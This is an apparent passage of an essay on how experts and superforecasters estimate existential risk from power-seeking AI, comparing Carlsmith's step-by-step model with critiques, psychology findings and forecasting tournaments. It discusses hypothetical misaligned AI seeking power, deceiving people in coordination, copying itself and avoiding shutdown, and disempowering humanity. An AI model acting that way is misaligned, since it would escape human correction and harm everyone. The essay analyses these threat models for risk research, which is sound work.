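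Soares's own probabilities for Carlsmith's three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to only 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he too had not fully assumed the earlier steps were true when estimating the later ones. The eight-point difference shows roughly how much the number of steps can change one person's estimate at a given time. It is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%, most of which must come from disagreement about AI.

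Part of that disagreement concerns how closely one step follows another. Soares thinks few AI systems that could do a trillion dollars of damage would be unable to kill everyone. If so, Carlsmith's fourth step would nearly guarantee the fifth. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising the fifth step's probability to reflect a closer connection. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate.

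Soares and Carlsmith disagree more about whether a disaster short of extinction would make the next one less likely. Soares points to COVID-19, after which governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith finds this fairly compelling, but notes that people reacted strongly to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He can imagine bans on research, and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters, if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control. Soares agrees that this might be enough, but expects AI to pass through the range where it could cause such a disaster too quickly for one to happen. Historians and political scientists can study how governments react to disasters, but they would need machine learning researchers to tell them whether a disaster short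 of extinction would come first.

Carlsmith anticipated some of the criticism. He warns in his report that readers may treat the steps as less connected than they are, that extra steps may lower the total, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps were false. For example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He therefore regards his total as a lower bound, though he doesn't think such cases make up most of the danger.

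Carlsmith wrote the three-step version to reduce the effect of the number of steps. In it, he gives a 35% probability that aligned systems are much harder to build, compared with 40% in the six-step version. He explains that the estimate is lower because the three-step version doesn't suppose strong incentives to build APS systems, and without such incentives fewer dangerous systems would seem attractive enough to deploy. He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80%, so the two estimates are consistent only if the probability that aligned systems are much harder to build is 15% without those incentives (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35).

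He also restated both versions to ask for the probability that each bad thing would not happen, to help readers who think it sounds more responsible to give any claim a low probability. Both gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this doesn't address the number of steps, since humanity is still safe if any one of the six bad things doesn't happen. Someone who gives each of them a 50% chance will conclude that humanity has a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares would prefer a list of things that must all go right. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

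Carlsmith answered that survival probably doesn't require all three, because a less competent community might still solve an easy problem. If people had even a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three was missing, their overall chance would be about 46%. We should likewise ask whether the outcome requires every one of his own steps before multiplying their probabilities.

Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, a forecaster whose own estimates for the six steps combined to 30%, objected that the steps lead readers to ask whether one particular system will disempower humanity. The reviewer argued that lasting safety requires reaching a state in which no developer anywhere releases such a system. This is harder than making one system safe, and it could justify very high probabilities of disempowerment that seem overconfident to anyone considering one system at a time. Carlsmith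 agreed that he could have emphasised this more.

Carlsmith's main defence is that using fewer steps can also mislead, because a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Psychologists have found that people sometimes rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone assessing that prediction should split it into parts. He thinks the skill lies in finding an argument's real divisions. If a hidden factor connects several steps, it should become a step itself. In Trump's case, that step might have been whether he was an unusually effective campaigner.

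Carlsmith doubts that any such factor connects all his steps. How hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how well governments respond to disasters. But he noticed that the steps might be connected in our beliefs even if nothing connects them in the world. Suppose a reader can't decide whether Yudkowsky or his critics understand AI better. If alignment turned out to be as hard as Yudkowsky expects, she would have reason to trust him more about everything else, including whether humanity could recover. The same problem arises when we combine estimates from a panel of experts. If half the members of every group give each step 0.9 and half give it 0.1, averaging within each group and multiplying three steps gives 0.125. But if a single disagreement about how powerful AI will be explains the split in every group, we should multiply each side's numbers first and then average the results,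 which gives 0.365.

Some statistical models of AI risk depend heavily on how the steps are related. Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* finds that including uncertainty about each part of the problem shifts the results towards low risk, "given certain structural assumptions". Independence between the parts would be an important one. Suppose that each of three steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If the steps are independent, half of the possible combinations give a total probability below 1%. If all three always take the same value, half of the possibilities give 73%. Carlsmith warns that when he drew random values for his own steps, the calculation left out some of the connections between them.

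### How splitting a question changes the answer

Psychologists have tested how people's estimates change when someone splits up a question. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Their best-known example was a car that won't start. When they removed some of the branches, people hardly noticed, and gave far too little probability to the causes no longer shown. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. When the researchers presented one branch as two, people thought it more important. Adding detail to the existing branches had only small effects.

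Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. In one study, they asked about the cause of a randomly chosen death. People who considered natural causes as a whole estimated their probability at 58% on average. Others considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

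These experiments split an event into different ways it could happen, whereas Carlsmith splits one into stages that must all happen, so they don't show that his total is too low. Soares bases that conclusion on the separate claim that people avoid extreme probabilities. The experiments do suggest that listing many routes to extinction will make it seem more likely, and that listing many ways to survive will do the same for survival. They also suggest that specialists will underestimate whatever the list omits, and we have no reason to think that AI researchers are less prone to this than car mechanics.

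### Breakdowns by route

Growiec and Prettner's formula adds up two routes to disaster. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (2025), gives a more detailed list. It sorts events in which AI is involved in killing all or almost all humans into five categories, according to whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. For four of these categories, the table summarises one of the paper's scenarios and lists the fields that could change its probability.

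| Who intends to kill | What happens | Relevant fields |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outnumber human voters and consumers. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve | Economics, law, political science, agriculture |
| States | Countries trade less and let drones enforce their "red lines". Automatic counterattacks grow into a world war | International relations, military studies, economics of trade |
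| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one releases a disease to which only its staff have a vaccine | Political science, sociology of organisations, virology |
| Individuals | People practise atrocities in simulated worlds, and the wish to destroy humanity becomes more common | Psychology, criminology, research on terrorism |
| AI itself | An AI system sets out to kill people | Machine learning, computer security |

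Critch and Tsimerman are concerned with killing, so their categories cover every case except extinction through falling birth rates. A war meant to kill only some people still counts as intentional if it kills nearly everyone, and a scenario that fits two categories belongs to the earlier one. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and a vivid story isn't evidence that something is likely. But their scenarios show how much Carlsmith's chain leaves to other fields. In the drone scenario, the machines do roughly what their owners told them to, so a complete solution to alignment might not prevent it.

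Routes combine differently from steps. An expert on one step can sometimes justify a low total alone. An expert on one route can sometimes justify a high total, because the total is at least as high as the probability of any single route, but she can't justify a low one. If a criminologist proved that no small group would ever try to destroy humanity, the other four routes would remain. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about blocking a single route, and add that one must also look for weaknesses that several routes share.

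Adding up separate experts' answers could also mislead. Suppose five specialists each give their own route a 30% chance of happening at some point if nothing else kills everyone first. The sum is 150%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five depend on the same thing, such as whether AI becomes extremely capable, that chance could be as low as 30%. A common cause therefore lowers the overall probability when any one route is enough for disaster, but raises it when every step has to happen.

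### What would have to save us

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask in *AI Survival Stories* what would have to happen for humanity to survive for the next few thousand years. They find four main possibilities, each with its own difficulties.

| What saves humanity | Main difficulty | Relevant fields |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been rapid, and even AI of human ability might be dangerous in large numbers | Machine learning, chip engineering |
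| People ban the research | Every developer gains by continuing, so the whole world would have to agree | International relations, economics, law, sociology of taboos |
| Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us | They may compete with people for resources and resist attempts to control them | Machine learning, game theory, law |
| People detect and disable every dangerous system | Every safeguard sometimes fails, and small risks add up over thousands of years | Computer security, safety engineering, machine learning |

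Law is relevant to AI systems' goals because, according to Cappelen and colleagues, such systems may be more willing to live peacefully with people who give them rights than with people who try to dominate them.

Cappelen and colleagues model the safeguards against AI doom as slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes line up. By "doom" they mean extinction, near-extinction, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. To estimate its probability, they multiply the chances that each of four safeguards fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%.

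Asking about survival is useful because it makes optimists defend their assumptions. Someone who thinks extinction scenarios are far-fetched may find that she has been relying on a worldwide ban lasting thousands of years. But the answer is still a product of uncertain numbers. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that if we have no idea how reliable each safeguard is, the relations between them make doom more likely than it first seems. The capability example shows how this can happen. Suppose AI is equally likely to be highly capable or not, and every safeguard fails with a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. Each safeguard on its own then has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that all four fail is 33%, not 6.25%.

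One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. An engineer would count the safety system as a success, while a political scientist might say that it prevented the accident that would have led to a ban. (Cappelen and colleagues don't suggest causing accidents. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when one happens.)

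A list of ways to survive can be incomplete too. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) describes a future with many powerful AI systems, some of them misaligned, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives there without banning AI, aligning every system or keeping the dangerous ones in check itself. Dung concludes that risk estimates based on ways of surviving tend to be too high because they miss some of those ways, while estimates like Carlsmith's tend to be too low because they miss ways of dying. He proposes using the first kind as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound were above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

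Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and would add Dung's scenario as a fifth way to survive. They doubt that they have missed much else, just as it would be odd if a friend skipped your party for a reason missing from your list of obvious ones, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. But people have a lot of experience of parties and none of living alongside superintelligent machines, and research on fault trees suggests that any list will seem more complete than it is.

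Dung's proposal has two limits. Leaving out routes makes a total too low only if the numbers for the included routes are right. If Carlsmith's step probabilities were too high, his 5% could exceed the true risk. The two estimates must also concern the same event. Carlsmith's covers catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years and include people's misuse of AI. A reader therefore can't conclude that the risk lies between Carlsmith's 5% and the illustrative 6.25% from Cappelen and colleagues.

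### If very high capability settles the later steps

If very high capability made every later step nearly certain, because no army, law or quarantine could hold out against such systems, the probability of catastrophe would be at least about as high as the probability that AI becomes that capable. Findings in political science or biology could then change the estimate only by affecting what happens with weaker systems. Soares's three-step estimate comes close to this. His last two steps have a combined probability of 90%, and about two-thirds of his 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe comes from the possibility that powerful AI won't arrive by 2070. Anyone who shares this view has good reason to give machine learning researchers most of the weight in the total. But an AI researcher who holds it is also making claims about other fields, because whether a highly capable system could defeat every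 government depends on weapons, computer security and how people cooperate, and whether it could reach the last survivors depends partly on biology and robotics.

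## Where AI experts and superforecasters disagree, step by step

Superforecasters have also estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps, and their estimates don't suggest that capable AI makes the later steps nearly certain. They were more worried than Carlsmith about whether people could build safe AI agents, but far less worried about what unsafe agents would do.

### The Good Judgment exercise

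The company Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the company's forecasters to review his report. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, each estimated the steps alone in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. After a last round of changes in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers.

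| Step, supposing all earlier steps | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 1.2 times higher |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 1.1 times higher |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 1.5 times higher |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 times lower |
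| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 times lower |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 times lower |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | about 25 times lower |

The superforecasters' first three figures multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, which would double his total if their last three figures matched his. But their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%, which lowers the total about 49-fold.

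If the first three steps hold, Carlsmith's figures give a 26% chance that the fourth and fifth also hold, while the superforecasters' medians give 1.25%. The estimates for the fifth step alone differ by a factor of eight. The disagreement about the sixth step is largely ethical.

The superforecasters' medians had moved further from Carlsmith's estimates since the first round. Between September and May, their medians for the first three steps rose from 67.5%, 85% and 50%, while those for the last three fell from 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%. We can't attribute all of this change to the discussion, because new people had joined and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime.

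### Why the superforecasters have two totals

The superforecasters also estimated the probability that all six steps would come true. Their median answer was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate steps.

They need not have been inconsistent, because medians don't multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Suppose three people estimate two steps:

| | First step | Second step | Own total |
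|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Cara | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Each person multiplied correctly, but the medians for the two steps multiply to only 4%, because Ann and Ben each gave one high number and neither of those numbers is a median.

The product of the estimates for each step can also be higher than the estimate of the total. In September 2022, the superforecasters' medians for the steps multiplied to 0.9%, while their median total was 0.3%.

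Good Judgment asked whether multiplying the steps gave a different answer from a direct estimate, because critics of Carlsmith's method had said it commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Most of the 21 superforecasters gave totals close to the product of their own steps, but some did not. One AI expert's six figures multiply to 0.4%, but their total was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their total was 5%. These forecasters may have been thinking of catastrophes that skip some of the steps, or they may have trusted their overall impression more than their arithmetic.

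The 1% is the better summary of the superforecasters' overall view, and it is only five times lower than Carlsmith's 5%. Their medians for the individual steps are more useful for finding where they disagreed with him.

### Carlsmith's other reviewers

Open Philanthropy also invited reviewers, most of whom had thought about AI risk before, including several philosophers. Carlsmith collected their figures in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Not counting Soares, eleven of them estimated the six steps, though two each left one step blank. The next table compares their medians with the superforecasters' medians from the first round, before any discussion.

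| Step | Superforecasters with AI expertise (10) | Other superforecasters (11) | Invited reviewers (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 89.5% | 82% | 80% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 65% | 40% | 57.5% |
| 4. Great damage | 13.5% | 40% | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 85% |
| Median of their own totals | 0.15% | about 0.3% | 2% |

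Here too, the invited reviewers and the superforecasters gave similar median estimates for the first three steps, but the reviewers gave much higher figures for disempowerment.

Expertise in AI doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Compared with the other superforecasters, those whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave almost the same answer on disempowerment. They were more pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic about avoiding a trillion dollars of damage, and their median total was lower. Each group was so small that replacing one or two people could have changed these medians noticeably.

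Individual estimates also fit the pattern much less closely. The philosopher David Wallace's total was 2%, mainly because he gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If they were, and the next two steps also held, he gave 95% to great damage and 75% to disempowerment. Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorems, gave 0.1% to the alignment step and 0.5% to disempowerment. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but a 90% chance that humanity would lose control if one happened. An anonymous academic computer scientist put the chance of losing control after such a disaster far below 1%.

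It's hard to separate the politics from the technology, because some reviewers' estimates of how well humanity would respond relied on their views of how AI would behave. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the disempowerment step a probability of 20%. He thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also later worked at OpenAI, gave it 95%, partly because he saw many ways the world might never get a suitable warning.

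### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison of experts and superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and earned money for persuading others. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

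Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, and that those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war too. Knowledge of machine learning is unlikely to explain this correlation, unless participants expected AI to cause the wars and epidemics. Part of it probably comes from their general views about how fragile the world is. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes the tournament's finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction.

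Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results, from the 38 questions whose answers were known. The experts did better on four measures of AI progress, having given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy also had no significant correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so we can't tell from the track record whose extinction figure to trust.

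### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other's arguments, so the Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration. The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and expected them to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance.

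Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where they tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap had narrowed by only about 5 points. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is little evidence of how far experts in general disagree. The small change is more informative, and misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

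The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and tested 33. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

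Part of the reason is mathematical. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't expect to change her mind much. She can give at most a 10% chance to finding evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 0.10 × 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The two groups would also change their estimates in response to different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A result in alignment research might therefore change the concerned group's estimate but barely affect the sceptics'. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group, probably because they already agreed about much of it. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields,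 and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Forecasting Research Institute lists four longer-term disagreements behind the gap:

- when AI will far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The first two steps belong mainly to machine learning, and the other two mainly to biology, robotics and political science. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

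The two sides' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that, at some point in the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The median concerned participant gave 40%. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

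### Surveys that ask only for a total

Most surveys ask for a single number, so they can't show which steps people disagree about. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 answers to one such question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Some of those invited to take the survey criticised it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regretted answering, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part and doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are worried about existential risk. An overall figure can show this,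 but not whether their worries concern matters they know about.

A question's wording can also change the total estimate. According to a reader's comment on the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.

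Agreement on a total can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models the same question as the researchers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models had probably learned much of their answer from published estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence. Models that cost more to use tended to give higher figures, but nobody knows whether this reflects better judgement.

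Kauk also asked each model for the most likely cause, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI. These answers don't show how likely the models rated each step towards that loss of control.

Working backwards from a total doesn't recover the probability of each step either. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for their four probabilities, so they invented sets of figures that roughly matched well-known totals. Their set for superforecasters has a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 10% chance for each of the other three, which gives 0.38%. But superforecasters have mostly put the chance of powerful AI arriving much higher than 20%, so the invented figures don't match their views on the steps, even though the total does.

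No comparable group seems to have published a forecast of Carlsmith's steps since May 2023, so the step-by-step evidence predates most of the AI agents now on sale.

### Two explanations of the gap

One explanation is that people who work on AI risk know how an AI system might go wrong but misjudge politics and human resilience, including how many ways governments, armies and ordinary people have of stopping it. The adversarial collaboration provides some support for this. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously. One admitted having largely left regulation out of the original estimate.

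But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because superforecasters with AI expertise didn't give disempowerment a much higher probability than other superforecasters did. People who already expect a catastrophe may also be more likely to go into AI safety, in which case their estimates came before their expertise. Superforecasters have no special knowledge of coups or wars either, and most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within two years.

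The other explanation is that the superforecasters were imagining systems that were too weak when they estimated the later steps. When Good Judgment also asked them about AGI, they gave it a 40% chance by 2070, half the 80% they gave APS systems. If AGI would count as an APS system, their forecasts imply that half of the futures with feasible APS systems have no AGI. They may have been imagining a disaster caused by something like a very good hacking program.

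This could easily produce a figure of 5%. Imagine a superforecaster who agrees with Carlsmith that extremely capable systems would have a 40% chance of disempowering humanity after doing a trillion dollars of damage. She gives weaker systems a 1% chance, and thinks only one such disaster in ten would involve extremely capable systems. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 5%. She and Carlsmith would disagree about which systems cause such disasters, but agree about governments' chances of defeating the most capable ones.

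Another of Good Judgment's questions supports this explanation. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI would lead to existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI existed by 2070. Carlsmith's figures imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible. The two estimates are close, though the superforecasters' question allowed an extra 130 years.

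Imagining weaker systems would not have been a mistake either, since Carlsmith's definition of APS systems covers them. It is harder to explain the low estimate from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration by saying that they imagined weaker systems. They expected AI to surpass people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100 and had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, but still gave existential catastrophe a probability of only 0.12%. Some of them said that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many tasks would still need people.

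Their answers about the next thousand years suggest that much of the disagreement is about speed. The median sceptic expected AI to become the main force in the world eventually, but only centuries after it had outperformed people at most work. If that is right, people would have generations to notice and correct mistakes. Whether the forecast is right depends partly on how fast AI improves after it reaches human level, a question for machine learning researchers, and partly on how quickly companies and governments hand over control, a question for economists and political scientists.

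Not all good forecasters give low figures. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Most of its members had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. This may mean forecasters become more worried once they take the argument seriously. But the group had recruited partly through friends and leaned towards effective altruism, so its members may have been more worried to begin with.

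Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the superforecasters' results. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. But he accepted that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, their lower ones should make him somewhat less worried.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

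The most direct test would be to give AI researchers and superforecasters the same detailed description of an AI system and ask both to estimate the fifth step. If the superforecasters' 5% rose to something like 40%, they had been imagining weaker systems. If it stayed near 5%, the disagreement would be about how well humanity can defend itself. Political scientists, military researchers and security specialists could help judge that, so they should answer the same question. If they sided with the superforecasters after reading the description, that would be good evidence that AI researchers had misjudged the politics.

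The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked how likely a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, rather than extinction, would be under different rates of AI progress. The median expert's estimate was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. If the increase were larger among superforecasters than among experts, that would suggest that superforecasters' lower estimates depend on expecting weaker AI.

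Experts and superforecasters now agree about many of the developments that would come before a loss of control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, they gave similar dates for AGI and almost identical forecasts of how much AI will affect society by 2040. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had raised their estimates of that effect about twice as much as the experts had. In the institute's next survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the median expert's 62%. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

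These answers are some evidence against the idea that the two groups expect governments to behave very differently, at least in the next few years. They also suggest that superforecasters are no longer less worried than AI experts about moderate-sized accidents. If superforecasters still think permanent disempowerment is unlikely, the two groups must now disagree mostly about the step from a costly accident to a permanent loss of control.

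If governments responded to the first large accident by quickly shutting down every similar system, including their rivals', people who had given the fifth step 40% would have good reason to lower their estimate. The superforecasters would have reason to raise their 5% if governments instead punished one company while other companies released more capable systems.
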